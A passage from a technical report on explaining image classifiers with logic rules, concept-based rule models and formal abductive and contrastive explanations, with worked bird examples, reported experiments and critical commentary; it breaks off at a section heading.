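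A rule learner called Aleph then picks an image from the target class, writes the most specific rule that is true of it, and looks for a more general rule that covers other images of the class and excludes the rest. It repeats this until nothing is left over. Images that fit no general rule go into the rule set as individual exceptions. One of the rules for teapots is:

$$\text{teapot}(A) \leftarrow \text{right\_of}(\text{spout}, \text{handle})$$

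In words, image $A$ shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both have positive relevance. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule only covers teapots that point to the right. A person also has to look at the channels and name them "spout" and "handle".

The CoReX experiments used images of natural and scrambled faces, women's and men's faces, teapots and vases, and cancerous and healthy tissue. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100%. The results cover both images that the network had seen in training and new ones, but the rule learner appears to have learned a separate set of rules from each group and then been scored on that same group. If so, the figures show that the rules can fit the network's outputs, which isn't hard for a learner that may list exceptions, but they don't show how well the rules would match its outputs on other images.

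In a second, more informative experiment, Finzel and colleagues switched off the channels that CoReX had left out as irrelevant, then also switched off the channels named in the rules, and compared the network's F1 scores.

| Task | Irrelevant channels off | Rule channels off too |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled faces, training images | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Scrambled faces, new images | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women and men, new images, rules for women | 0.87 | 0.81 |
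| Tissue, new images | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Teapots and vases, training images | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the faces, the network clearly needed the channels in the rules. For the teapots, the rules agreed with 99.7% of the network's predictions, but the network did just as well with all the channels in those rules switched off. Other channels must have carried enough information to replace them. The experiment also doesn't test the relations, because switching off a spout channel removes the spout rather than moving it to the other side of the pot.

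Finzel and colleagues also found that one rule for recognising women relied on an artefact at the border of a picture. When they barred the rule learner from using the artefact, it found other rules with the same fidelity except on that one picture. They present this as a way for users to correct an explanation. Because the network hadn't changed, two different rule sets described it almost equally well, and fidelity couldn't be used to tell which was closer to what the network computes, a conclusion they don't draw.

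Four bird experts also ranked explanations of a bird classifier by usefulness. They preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either alone. Agreement among the experts was moderate for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and low for blackbirds (0.18). Nobody tested whether the explanations helped the experts predict the classifier's output.

### Predicates from internal features

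*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers that a trained network passes to its linear head as features, and needs no concept labels or retraining. For a given photograph, it ranks these features by their contribution to the predicted class's logit. It then starts with only the head's constants and adds the features back one by one, updating the logits of all classes, until the originally predicted class has the highest logit. The features added back form a compact set, which for the toy classifier's first photograph contains only the neck patch.

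The set reproduces the prediction when every other feature is set to zero. This is a weak form of sufficiency, because the other features are rarely all zero in a real photograph. The set is also not necessarily the smallest that works, because the ranking is based only on the predicted class. A feature can therefore be added early even if it raises another class's logit more.

The sets are very small. On ImageNet, the median size was 1 feature out of 2,048 for a ResNet-50, 3 out of 768 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and 4 and 7 for two other networks. Some features recur across many classes, and one was in the compact set for at least 1% of the images in 534 of the 1,000 classes.

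Next, Geng and colleagues turn each feature into a predicate, a statement that is true or false of an image. For every class, they set the threshold at the feature's lowest value among the training images in which it was selected, or at its highest value if the values are negative. The predicate is true when the feature reaches the threshold. On new images, at least 98.6% of the selected features had a predicate for that class, and at least 97.4% of those reached the threshold.

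These percentages show that the thresholds carry over to new images. They don't measure fidelity, because the method doesn't use the predicates to predict the class. It takes the network's prediction as given, looks up the predicates for that class, and reports which ones hold. Geng and colleagues state that the same sequence of features can occur in different classes. VisionLogic therefore produces predicates that rules could use, but no rule that assigns a class.

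The last step links each predicate to part of the image. The method draws boxes around the strongest areas of a heatmap for the feature, blurs those parts of the image and recomputes the feature. If the feature falls below its threshold, the boxes become the explanation. If not, the method includes weaker areas and tries again. If that also fails, it starts over with a second kind of heatmap.

On 100 images per network, the search succeeded for 274 of 276 predicates in the vision transformer and 116 of 129 in the ResNet. The accepted boxes were large, covering a median of 24% of the image for the transformer and 46% for the ResNet. Blurring randomly placed boxes of similar size also switched off 105 of the 129 ResNet predicates, so the test is weak evidence of which part of the image mattered for the ResNet's predicates.

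A successful blur shows that the feature fell below its threshold, but the predicted class may stay the same. Geng and colleagues caution that a blurred patch is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the feature may be responding to the blur itself as well as to the loss of the patch's original content. They call separating these two effects an open problem.

### A study with 465 participants

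Geng and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people anticipate a model's predictions. Of 531 people recruited online, 465 passed the screening. Each participant had one of three tasks: detecting a bias in a husky-or-wolf classifier, working out the less obvious strategy of an otter-or-beaver classifier, or understanding the mistakes of a classifier of kit foxes and red foxes. In three rounds, participants studied 5, 10 and 15 images with the model's predictions. After each round, they guessed its predictions for 7 new images shown without explanations.

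One group saw no explanations and another saw saliency maps. The other three saw boxes produced by VisionLogic and two earlier methods, ACE and CRAFT, respectively. ACE clusters image segments that the network represents similarly. CRAFT breaks concepts down recursively and measures how sensitive the prediction is to them. The table gives each group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations.

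| Task | Saliency maps | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On huskies and wolves, people shown VisionLogic's explanations guessed the model's predictions significantly better than every other group, including the one shown no explanations. By the last round they guessed 91% correctly, against 70% for the group without explanations. On otters and beavers, VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16), and its group had only 18 people. On foxes, the groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.058), and no method did better than no explanation.

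The first result is good evidence that the boxes can expose a bias, but it doesn't support the logic because participants saw only boxes on photographs, not predicates or formulas.

### Combinations that never occurred

A formula's fidelity on held-out examples is evidence of its fidelity on similar examples. If a formula agrees with a model on all of 3,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of images from the same source. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on such images.

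In *Logic Explained Networks*, each formula begins with "for all" and covers every possible combination of concept values. Ciravegna and colleagues say that training can enforce a formula only on the combinations in the data, and that they assume it holds for the rest. This is a big assumption for the bird data. Barbiero and colleagues use species-level labels, as Koh and colleagues did, so the annotations contain at most 200 distinct combinations, while 108 attributes allow $2^{108}$, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The encoder's mistakes add some variety, but far too little to matter.

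Two formulas can agree on all the data and differ elsewhere, as the digit example shows. Barbiero and colleagues report that only their method recovered the correct definition of an even number, which they write as an exclusive "or" of zero, two, four, six and eight. The extracted formula requires one of these digits to be present and all nine others to be absent. The two are equivalent for images of a single digit. But if the encoder detects both a 2 and a 3 in messy handwriting, the exclusive "or" makes the image even and the matching definition of odd makes it odd as well, while the extracted formulas make it neither.

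The problem also occurs with ordinary inputs. The extracted formula for patients who don't recover is "cancer, or old age together with an abnormal intravenous value on the first day". For an old patient with that abnormal value and no liver disease, stroke or cancer, the formulas for recovery and non-recovery are both true. For a younger patient with liver disease but no stroke or cancer, both are false. The network predicts one outcome for each patient, so in each case at least one formula misdescribes its prediction. Comparing the two formulas is enough to show this, without any test data.

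Unseen combinations of concepts matter most when somebody intervenes. An ornithologist who corrects one concept and leaves the rest unchanged may well create a combination that no photograph had, and she would consult the rule to learn what the model will then predict.

An analyst can fill in the missing rows by querying the network directly. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* describes the truth table as the result of feeding true-or-false vectors into the network, and four concepts give only 16 vectors. In the toy classifier, eight queries would show that a striped wing alone doesn't rule out a warbler. With 108 concepts, a complete table is too large to compute. An analyst who tabulates only the few concepts in a formula has to fix the others at some value, because the network still takes them as input.

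Even a complete table covers only the values 0 and 1. The photograph's values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45 round to a row where the table is correct, but the classifier still classifies the photograph as a sparrow. Ruling out such cases requires either a proof that holds over a whole range of values or a model that computes its prediction with the rule itself.

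## Can the rule itself make the prediction?

If a model computes the class by evaluating a rule on its concepts, nobody has to measure how well the rule matches the model, because the rule is the last step of the computation. But in most of these designs a neural network generates or selects the rule, so a person who can read the rule may still not know why the model used that one.

### A new rule for each input

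Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner. It starts from a concept embedding model, in which each concept $i$ has both a truth value $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a vector. For each class, two small networks turn the vector into two numbers. The role $\phi_i$ is 1 if the concept should appear in the rule as it is and 0 if it should appear with "not" in front. The relevance $\psi_i$ is 0 if the rule should leave the concept out. The class then depends on the truth values and the rule:

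$$\hat{y} = \min_i \max\{1-\psi_i,\ \ell_i\}, \qquad \ell_i = \min\{\max(1-\phi_i,\, c_i),\ \max(1-c_i,\, \phi_i)\}$$

Here the minimum stands for "and" and the maximum for "or". The term $\ell_i$ equals $c_i$ when the role is 1 and $1-c_i$ when it is 0. A concept with zero relevance contributes 1, which can't lower the minimum.

The toy bird classifier's first photograph has values of 0.9 for the neck patch, 0.2 for the striped wing and 0.1 for the curved beak. If the networks for "warbler" produce the rule "patch and no stripes", the patch contributes 0.9, the stripes contribute 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the beak contributes 1 because it is irrelevant. The output for "warbler" is the minimum of these values, 0.8.

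The roles and relevances can also take values between 0 and 1. If the relevance of the stripes were 0.5, even a fully striped wing would only bring the output down to 0.5, and a rule printed in words doesn't show this. The omission seems to matter little in simple cases. For the rules that Barbiero and colleagues list from three tasks with known answers, rounding changed the label at most 0.02% of the time.

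One of these tasks was to add two handwritten digits without labels for the digits themselves. The Deep Concept Reasoner got 97.4% of the sums right, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that had been given the rules of addition.

Every input gets its own rule, so there is no list of rules to inspect before the model is used. Barbiero and colleagues suggest collecting the rules produced on the training data, rounding them and joining them with "or". They concede that the combined rule may not match the model's exact reasoning, so fidelity is again a problem. *CLMN* (2025) applies a similar rule layer to text, but its developers expect a classifier based on the rules alone to perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the text's feature vectors.

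### Choosing from stored rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner keeps a fixed store of rules for each class. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, train the rules together with the rest of the model. Each rule assigns every concept one of three roles: positive, negative or irrelevant. A neural network called the selector takes the input $x$ and gives each rule $j$ a probability. The prediction is:

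$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_j p(s=j \mid x) \prod_{i \in P_j} c_i \prod_{i \in N_j} (1-c_i)$$

where $s$ is the selected rule, and $P_j$ and $N_j$ are the positive and negative concepts of rule $j$.

The toy classifier's true rule, "patch, unless the wing is striped and the beak is curved as well", can be stored as two rules, "patch and no stripes" and "patch and no curved beak". On the first photograph, their values are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.75. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues round the concept values first, which makes both rules true and the output 1.

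The two rules are not equivalent to their "or", however. Suppose a bird has the patch, a striped wing and a straight beak. The second rule is true and the first is false. With the same selector probabilities the output is 0.3, so the model rejects "warbler" even though one of its warbler rules holds. The full formula has to include the selection:

$$\text{warbler} \leftrightarrow (s_1 \land \text{patch} \land \lnot\text{stripes}) \lor (s_2 \land \text{patch} \land \lnot\text{curved beak})$$

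where $s_j$ means that the selector picked rule $j$.

Debot and colleagues compared the model with ordinary concept bottlenecks, the Deep Concept Reasoner and a network without concepts. The first two columns show results for bottlenecks with a linear head and bottlenecks with a small neural network as the head.

| Task | Linear head | Neural head | Deep Concept Reasoner | Memory Reasoner | No concepts |
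|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| Same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.0% | 72.5% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Even or odd digit | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Faces | 49.0% | 50.3% | 35.7% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 45.2% | 83.7% | 67.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Birds | 50.6% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 64.1% |

The bird figures come from the first 10 species in CUB. They measure how well a model ranks birds of a species above other birds, not its accuracy, and 50% is chance. The Deep Concept Reasoner did no better than chance, and the other models did only slightly better.

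The linear head's zeros result from how the task was set up. Each of the 19 possible sums was a separate yes-or-no question, and a pair of digits counted as correct only if all 19 answers were right. A weighted sum can't separate the pairs that add to 7 from those that don't. It would have to be above the threshold for (3, 4) and (4, 3) but below it for (3, 3) and (4, 4). This is impossible because the first two pairs together use the same four weights as the last two, so their combined scores are equal. A linear head can add perfectly if the class with the highest logit wins, as in an ordinary classifier. For digits $a$ and $b$, one solution is to give sum $k$ the logit $k(a+b) - k^2/2$, which is highest when $k = a+b$.

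The neural head is the fairer comparison. The Memory Reasoner matches it on the complete digit tasks and does slightly better on the reviews. It does clearly better on the faces and on the digits with missing concepts.

### How much the selector decides

The Memory Reasoner's advantage must come from its selector, which received the network's representation of the images and could pick a different rule for a 0 than for a 1. With the concepts for 0 and 1 removed, the pairs (0, 7) and (1, 7) have identical concept values but different sums. If all digits are equally common, a head that receives only correct concept values can get at most 82% of the pairs right, but the Memory Reasoner got 94.7%. The selected rule is the true last step of the computation, but for these two pairs, a neural network's choice of rule determines whether the answer is 7 or 8.

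Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any answer for any input if the store contains three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. For "yes" it picks the first rule, and for "no" it picks whichever of the other two is false. They present this as a strength, because the model can match the accuracy of any neural network regardless of its concepts, but they acknowledge that with these rules "the selector simply becomes a proxy" for the class. The Deep Concept Reasoner can also produce any answer, since its networks can choose each concept's role to make the rule true or false.

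To discourage empty rules, Debot and colleagues add a factor to the training objective whenever the correct answer is "yes". The factor is the product of one score per concept, which is 1 if the concept's role in the selected rule matches the example, 0.5 if the concept is irrelevant and 0 if its role contradicts the example. For a warbler with a patch, no stripes and a straight beak, the always-true rule gets 0.5³ = 0.125, "patch and no stripes" gets 0.5, and the rule that names all three concepts correctly gets 1. Training therefore favours rules that describe typical members of the class. The objective has no such factor when the answer is "no", so the rule behind a rejection may be any rule that happens to be false.

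If the concepts are sufficient for the task, a simpler remedy is to give the selector only the concept predictions. With this change, the model still reached 97.3% on the complete digit task. Where concepts are missing, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the additional information visible. A person specifies which concepts may influence which class, and everything else goes through a separate channel that training discourages the model from relying on. They also propose a measure of how much the predictions depend on the concepts and how much on the channel. This design controls which concepts matter for a class, but the model still combines them with learned weights rather than a rule that a person can read.

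### Rules for the concepts as well

In the Memory Reasoner, the concepts themselves still come straight from a neural network. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extend the stored rules to them. An encoder predicts a few source concepts and a vector of further information about the input. The model then derives the other concepts, and finally the class, one after another. For concept $i$ with stored rules $k$, the prediction is:

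$$p(C_i=1) = \sum_k p(S_i=k \mid e, c_{\text{par}(i)}) \cdot l_{ik}(c_{\text{par}(i)})$$

Here $e$ is the vector from the encoder, $c_{\text{par}(i)}$ are the values of the concepts that appear in the rules for $i$, and $l_{ik}$ is 1 if rule $k$ holds for those values and 0 otherwise. The model learns an order of the concepts, and the rules for a concept can only use concepts that come before it. This prevents circular definitions, such as two concepts that each depend on the other.

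Two of the rules it learned for birds are:

- black throat ← no yellow throat
- black throat ← black upperparts and no yellow throat and brown forehead

For a bird with black upperparts whose throat and forehead are neither yellow nor brown, the first rule is true and the second is false. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and ignores the other stored rules, the output is 0.8 and the model concludes that the throat is black. If a user then corrects "yellow throat" from absent to present, both rules become false, so the conclusion changes whatever probabilities the selector assigns to the two. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. In experiments on four datasets, corrections to some concepts improved the hierarchical model's overall concept accuracy far more than that of a network that predicts each concept separately.

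As a general claim about birds, the first rule is false, because many birds have throats that are neither yellow nor black. The model learned a similar rule, "hooves ← long neck", from photographs of everyday objects. Debot and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because a rule only has to be right for the inputs it is selected for. But it means that a reader can tell from the stored rules which conclusions the model could reach, but not when it would reach them.

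The accuracy charts show that the hierarchical model predicted concepts about as accurately as its competitors. When concepts were removed from the digit task, the hierarchical model kept its accuracy on the sums, while the ordinary bottleneck lost accuracy.

### Checking the rules against a constraint

A fixed store allows something that neither a linear head nor the Deep Concept Reasoner offers in this form: a user can prove statements about the model in terms of its concepts before using it. Suppose an ornithologist wants to be sure of "if black wings, then not pigeon", and the store has two rules for pigeons: "grey body and no black wings" and "short beak and no black wings". The constraint has to hold whichever rule the selector picks. Debot and colleagues therefore introduce a true-or-false variable for each rule and require exactly one of them to be true:

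$$(s_1 \oplus s_2) \land \big(\text{pigeon} \leftrightarrow (s_1 \land \text{grey} \land \lnot\text{black wings}) \lor (s_2 \land \text{short beak} \land \lnot\text{black wings})\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". A model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds in every possible case, looks for values that make this formula true while "black wings" and "pigeon" are both true. It finds none, because every way of being a pigeon rules out black wings. This proves the constraint for every combination of concepts, including those that never occurred in the data.

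If the second rule were just "short beak", the checker would find a counterexample: a bird with a short beak and black wings for which the selector picks the second rule. This doesn't prove that the model would ever make the mistake, because the formula specifies only that the selector picks one rule, and the real selector might never pick the second rule for a bird with black wings. A successful check does guarantee that the model never makes the mistake.

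The encoding treats rule selection as all or nothing, whereas the model averages over its rules. This difference doesn't matter when concept values are rounded, because each rule is then either 0 or 1, and their average can exceed one half only if at least one rule is true. Without rounding, the formula and the model can disagree. For example, if the patch has a value of 0.6 and the stripes 0.4, "patch and no stripes" is true after rounding, but its value in the model is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36, too low to predict a warbler.

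It is also much easier to prove that a class is ruled out than that it is predicted. To prove "if patch and no stripes, then warbler", every stored warbler rule would have to be true of all such birds, since the selector might pick any of these rules. One rule that can never be true makes every proof of this kind fail. The store for faces seems to have contained such rules, which the selector can pick to reject a class.

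Debot and colleagues ran small checks on the 2024 model. For the digits, they confirmed that no prediction relies on two different digits being in the same image. For the faces, they confirmed "if bald, then not wavy hair" in a version with 12 concepts. Their checker tried every combination of concept values, which for 12 concepts is 4,096. They point out that standard verification tools can be used when there are too many combinations to try. The hierarchical model allows the same kind of check, and the constraint on pigeons is adapted from an example in that paper. For both models, "black wings" in the proof means that the model predicted black wings, whether or not the bird has them.

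### Logic gates and a weighted sum

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, do without a selector. They insert a layer of logic gates between the concepts and an ordinary linear head. Each unit in the layer takes a pair of concepts $A$ and $B$, and there are 16 possible gates, one for each way of filling in a truth table with two inputs. So that the network can be trained, each gate is written as a formula that also works for values between 0 and 1:

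| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| A and B | $AB$ |
| A or B | $A + B - AB$ |
| A or B but not both | $A + B - 2AB$ |
| A and not B | $A - AB$ |
| If A then B | $1 - A + AB$ |

The unit learns a weight $g_q$ for every gate $q$, and the weights sum to 1. Its output is the largest weighted result, and the head adds up the outputs of all $p$ units:

$$\hat{z}_i = \max_q\, g_q\, z_q(A,B), \qquad F_k = \sum_{i=1}^{p} V_{ki}\, \hat{z}_i$$

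where $F_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $V_{ki}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to that class. The outputs $\hat{z}_i$ are called predicates.

Suppose one unit pairs the neck patch (0.9) with the striped wing (0.2) and has learned weights of 0.7 for "patch and not stripes" and 0.3 for "patch or stripes". The first gate gives 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, and the second gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. The weighted values are 0.504 and 0.276, and the unit outputs the larger, 0.504. If the unit's weight for "warbler" is 3, it adds about 1.5 to the warbler logit.

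For a bird with a fully striped wing and no patch, the first gate gives 0 and the second gives 1. The output is now 0.3, from the "or" gate. Unless training puts nearly all of a unit's weight on one gate, the unit doesn't stand for a single logical expression. To describe the logic of a class, Vemuri and colleagues find which gate gave each unit's maximum for each image, then average across the class's images.

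The final weighted sum is a bigger obstacle to reading the model as logic. Vemuri and colleagues call $F_k$ a logic formula, but it is a class logit. On CUB, the head has 50,000 weights, one for each pairing of 250 predicates with 200 species. As with single concepts, whether a class needs both of two predicates or only one can depend on a rival class's score. Every gate formula is a linear combination of $A$, $B$, $AB$ and a constant. Apart from the switching between gates, the model is therefore a linear classifier over single concepts and products of two concepts.

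The concept pairs are also less meaningful than they seem, because they are chosen at random. Vemuri and colleagues tried learning which concepts to pair and found that random pairs worked equally well. One learned predicate for a beach house is "has a railing or is used as a place of reading". Training determined its gate and class weight, but railings and reading were paired by chance.

The gain in accuracy is real, though its size depends on the comparison. All figures in the table are accuracies on validation data.

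| Model | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with linear head | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Bottleneck with neural head | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| LogicCBM, 8 gates | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |
| LogicCBM, three logic layers | 58.8% | 86.3% | 67.7% |

The six-point lead on birds is smaller when the comparison is with the jointly trained linear bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, which got 80.1% right. This comparison is rough because that model used 112 attributes instead of 312 and its figure is for test data. On a collection of scenes with over 500 classes, the LogicCBM and the linear bottleneck both reached about 85%.

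Vemuri and colleagues take the drop in accuracy when going from 16 gates to 8 as evidence that varied gates matter. But the smaller set did much worse on birds than the plain linear head, even though it still includes gates that pass a concept through unchanged. Part of the drop may come from training difficulties or from having fewer units than concepts. Stacking logic layers would allow predicates with more than two concepts, but it lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The stacked versions also had much smaller layers, with 60 units in each of three layers for the 200 bird classes.

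The best evidence that the gates can recover true rules comes from artificial data. On pictures of spheres, cones and other shapes, where a logical expression defined each class, the LogicCBM found the right expression in every reported case and made no errors. The Deep Concept Reasoner's error was between 0.4% and 1.7%. However, this experiment used the predicates directly as the classes, without the weighted sum, which is the hardest part to read as logic.

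### Training and labels

Memory models take some care to train. For the 2024 model, Debot and colleagues restarted the selector every 10 to 40 passes through the data to keep it from settling on a poor choice of rules. They also tuned the balance between correct predictions and typical rules separately for each task, using values from 0.1 to 30. They stored at most 3 rules per bird species and 20 per sum of digits. In the hierarchical model, every concept may appear in the rules for every other, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the number of concepts. Debot and colleagues estimate 12 hours for one run of the bird experiment and 33 hours for one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. LogicCBMs need no additional training objective, and they pair concepts at random, so they need no search for pairs.

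These models normally need concept labels, though other models can supply them. For CIFAR-10, the hierarchical model used labels from a model trained on images and text. For CIFAR-100, Vemuri and colleagues asked a language model for 925 concepts to describe the classes. A person can also supply rules that replace some of the labels. When Debot and colleagues gave the hierarchical model the rules that define 18 of the digit task's concepts in terms of the other 10, it stayed accurate with far fewer labelled examples.

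Labels only help a reader if the model's concepts stay close to them, and the LogicCBM results suggest that this can conflict with accuracy. The best bird model gave concept errors a weight of 0.01 relative to species errors during training. With a weight of 0.1, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 47.2%, and with equal weights it fell to 41.9%. A low weight lets training shift the concept values towards whatever helps tell the species apart, which can cause concept leakage. The gate may then compute "spotted wing and not grey belly" exactly, but from two values that no longer quite represent those features.

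## What does a formal explanation guarantee, and what does it cost to find?

With the rule-based models in the previous section, a user can prove things about combinations of concepts that no photograph showed. An ordinary trained classifier has no stored rules, but a user can still prove something about each of its predictions. A formal explanation is a set of features with such a proof. The proof might show, for example, that the prediction stays the same as long as these features keep their current values, whatever values the other features take. The features can be pixels, columns of a table or concepts.

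*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a bank loan example to illustrate why the proof matters. Without a proof, the facts given to explain a refusal may also fit an applicant whom the model approves, in which case they don't explain the refusal.

### Four definitions

The model $M$ assigns an input $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$ to class $k$. The set $\mathbb{F}$ contains every combination of allowed feature values. Canizales and colleagues state the definitions as follows.

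A set of features $X$ is a weak abductive explanation (WeakAXp) if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j \in X} x_j = v_j\Big) \rightarrow M(x) = k$$

A set of features $X$ is called a sufficient set if every allowed input that agrees with $v$ on those features also gets class $k$.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with nothing to spare:

$$\text{WeakAXp}(X) \land \forall X' \subsetneq X:\ \lnot\text{WeakAXp}(X')$$

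In words, $X$ is sufficient, and no smaller set inside it is.

A weak contrastive explanation (WeakCXp) is about changing the prediction:

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j \notin X} x_j = v_j\Big) \land M(x) \neq k$$

At least one way of changing only features in $X$ gives a different class. Other changes to the same features may not change the class.

A contrastive explanation is again one with nothing to spare:

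$$\text{WeakCXp}(X) \land \forall X' \subsetneq X:\ \lnot\text{WeakCXp}(X')$$

In words, changing features in $X$ can change the prediction, and changing features in any smaller set inside it can't.

An implicant of a formula is a list of conditions that together make the formula true, and it is prime if every condition is needed. An abductive explanation is a prime implicant of the statement "the model predicts $k$", with every condition taken from the input $v$. Some researchers use the older term from logic and call it a prime implicant explanation, and others call it a sufficient reason.

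### A rule with three concepts

Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" exactly when (A and B) or C is true, and the input has all three concepts. These concepts give eight sets to consider.

| Set | Sufficient when held fixed? | Can changing it give "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| A | no | no |
| B | no | no |
| C | yes | no |
| A, B | yes | no |
| A, C | yes | yes |
| B, C | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | yes | yes |

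The abductive explanations are {A, B} and {C}. Every other sufficient set contains C and at least one unnecessary concept. Changing the prediction to "no" requires removing C and either A or B, so the contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}.

Each family determines the other, because the minimal hitting sets of one are the members of the other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one element with every member of the family, and it is minimal if no element can be removed without missing a member. {C} is a minimal hitting set of {A, C} and {B, C} because both contain C. The only other minimal hitting set is {A, B}, since a hitting set without C needs A for the first member and B for the second. In the opposite direction, a hitting set of {A, B} and {C} must contain C and either A or B, so the minimal ones are {A, C} and {B, C}.

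Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that this holds for any classifier that can be written in logic. They derive it from a 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty systems, but the reason is simple. If a set shares no features with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to vary, so the prediction can change and the set isn't sufficient. Conversely, if a set isn't sufficient, changing features outside it can alter the prediction, so some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside the set.

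A feature that can change the prediction by itself therefore belongs to every abductive explanation. The duality covers changes of the prediction to any other class, but Ignatiev and colleagues note that it does not hold when the question is why the model predicted one class rather than another specific class.

These sets also distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", the two rules that had identical Shapley values earlier in the report. When A and B are both present, "A and B" has one abductive explanation, {A, B}, and two contrastive ones, {A} and {B}. "A or B" has two abductive explanations, {A} and {B}, and one contrastive one, {A, B}.

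### Finding one explanation

The standard method for finding an abductive explanation works by deletion:

1. Start with the set of all features.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, drop the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

This takes one check per feature. In the example, checking A, B and C in that order drops A and B, leaving {C}. Checking C first drops only C, leaving {A, B}.

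One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If removing a feature would have made the larger set insufficient, removing it after other features are gone would too.

The result is subset-minimal, but it may not be the smallest explanation, as {A, B} shows. *Computing Short SAT Implicants via Ising/QUBO Encodings* (2026) calls this kind of minimality local because it rules out redundant elements within a set but does not compare the set with sets of different elements.

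A similar algorithm finds a contrastive explanation. It lets every feature vary, then returns features to their original values one at a time as long as the prediction can still change. Ignatiev and colleagues report that finding one contrastive explanation can take as few checks as the logarithm of the number of features, whereas every known method for finding an abductive one needs a linear number in the worst case.

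### Finding all of them

A single abductive explanation can mislead. Someone who sees only {A, B} may conclude that losing A would change the answer, when C would keep it at "yes". Ignatiev and colleagues use the duality to find all explanations of both kinds in one search:

1. Find a minimal set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and doesn't contain any abductive explanation found so far. If there is none, stop.
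2. Check whether this candidate is sufficient.
3. If it is, record it as an abductive explanation. It needs no shrinking, because every smaller set inside it misses a known contrastive explanation.
4. If it isn't, the check produces a counterexample. Take the features whose values differ from the input, shrink them to a contrastive explanation and record that.
5. Return to step 1.

On the three-concept rule, the search might go like this:

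| Candidate | Sufficient? | Recorded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | contrastive: {A, C} |
| A | no | contrastive: {B, C} |
| C | yes | abductive: {C} |
| A, B | yes | abductive: {A, B} |

The next candidate would have to share an element with each contrastive explanation without containing C or the pair A and B. No such set exists, so the search stops, having found all four explanations.

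Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on six datasets of people, loans and emails. The classifiers were ensembles of shallow decision trees, with 50 trees per class. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints) did the checks. The table gives averages per input.

| Dataset | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
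| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 |
| Spam | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 |

The slowest input, in the German credit data, took 193 seconds. There were more contrastive explanations, but they were shorter on average, and many contained only one feature.

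Complete lists like these are possible only when there are few explanations. Suppose the rule is "at least 10 of these 20 concepts", and the input has all 20. Any 10 concepts form an abductive explanation (184,756 in total), and any 11 form a contrastive one (167,960 in total). The number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so no algorithm can list them all quickly. The deletion method still finds one explanation in 20 checks.

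### How hard the checks are

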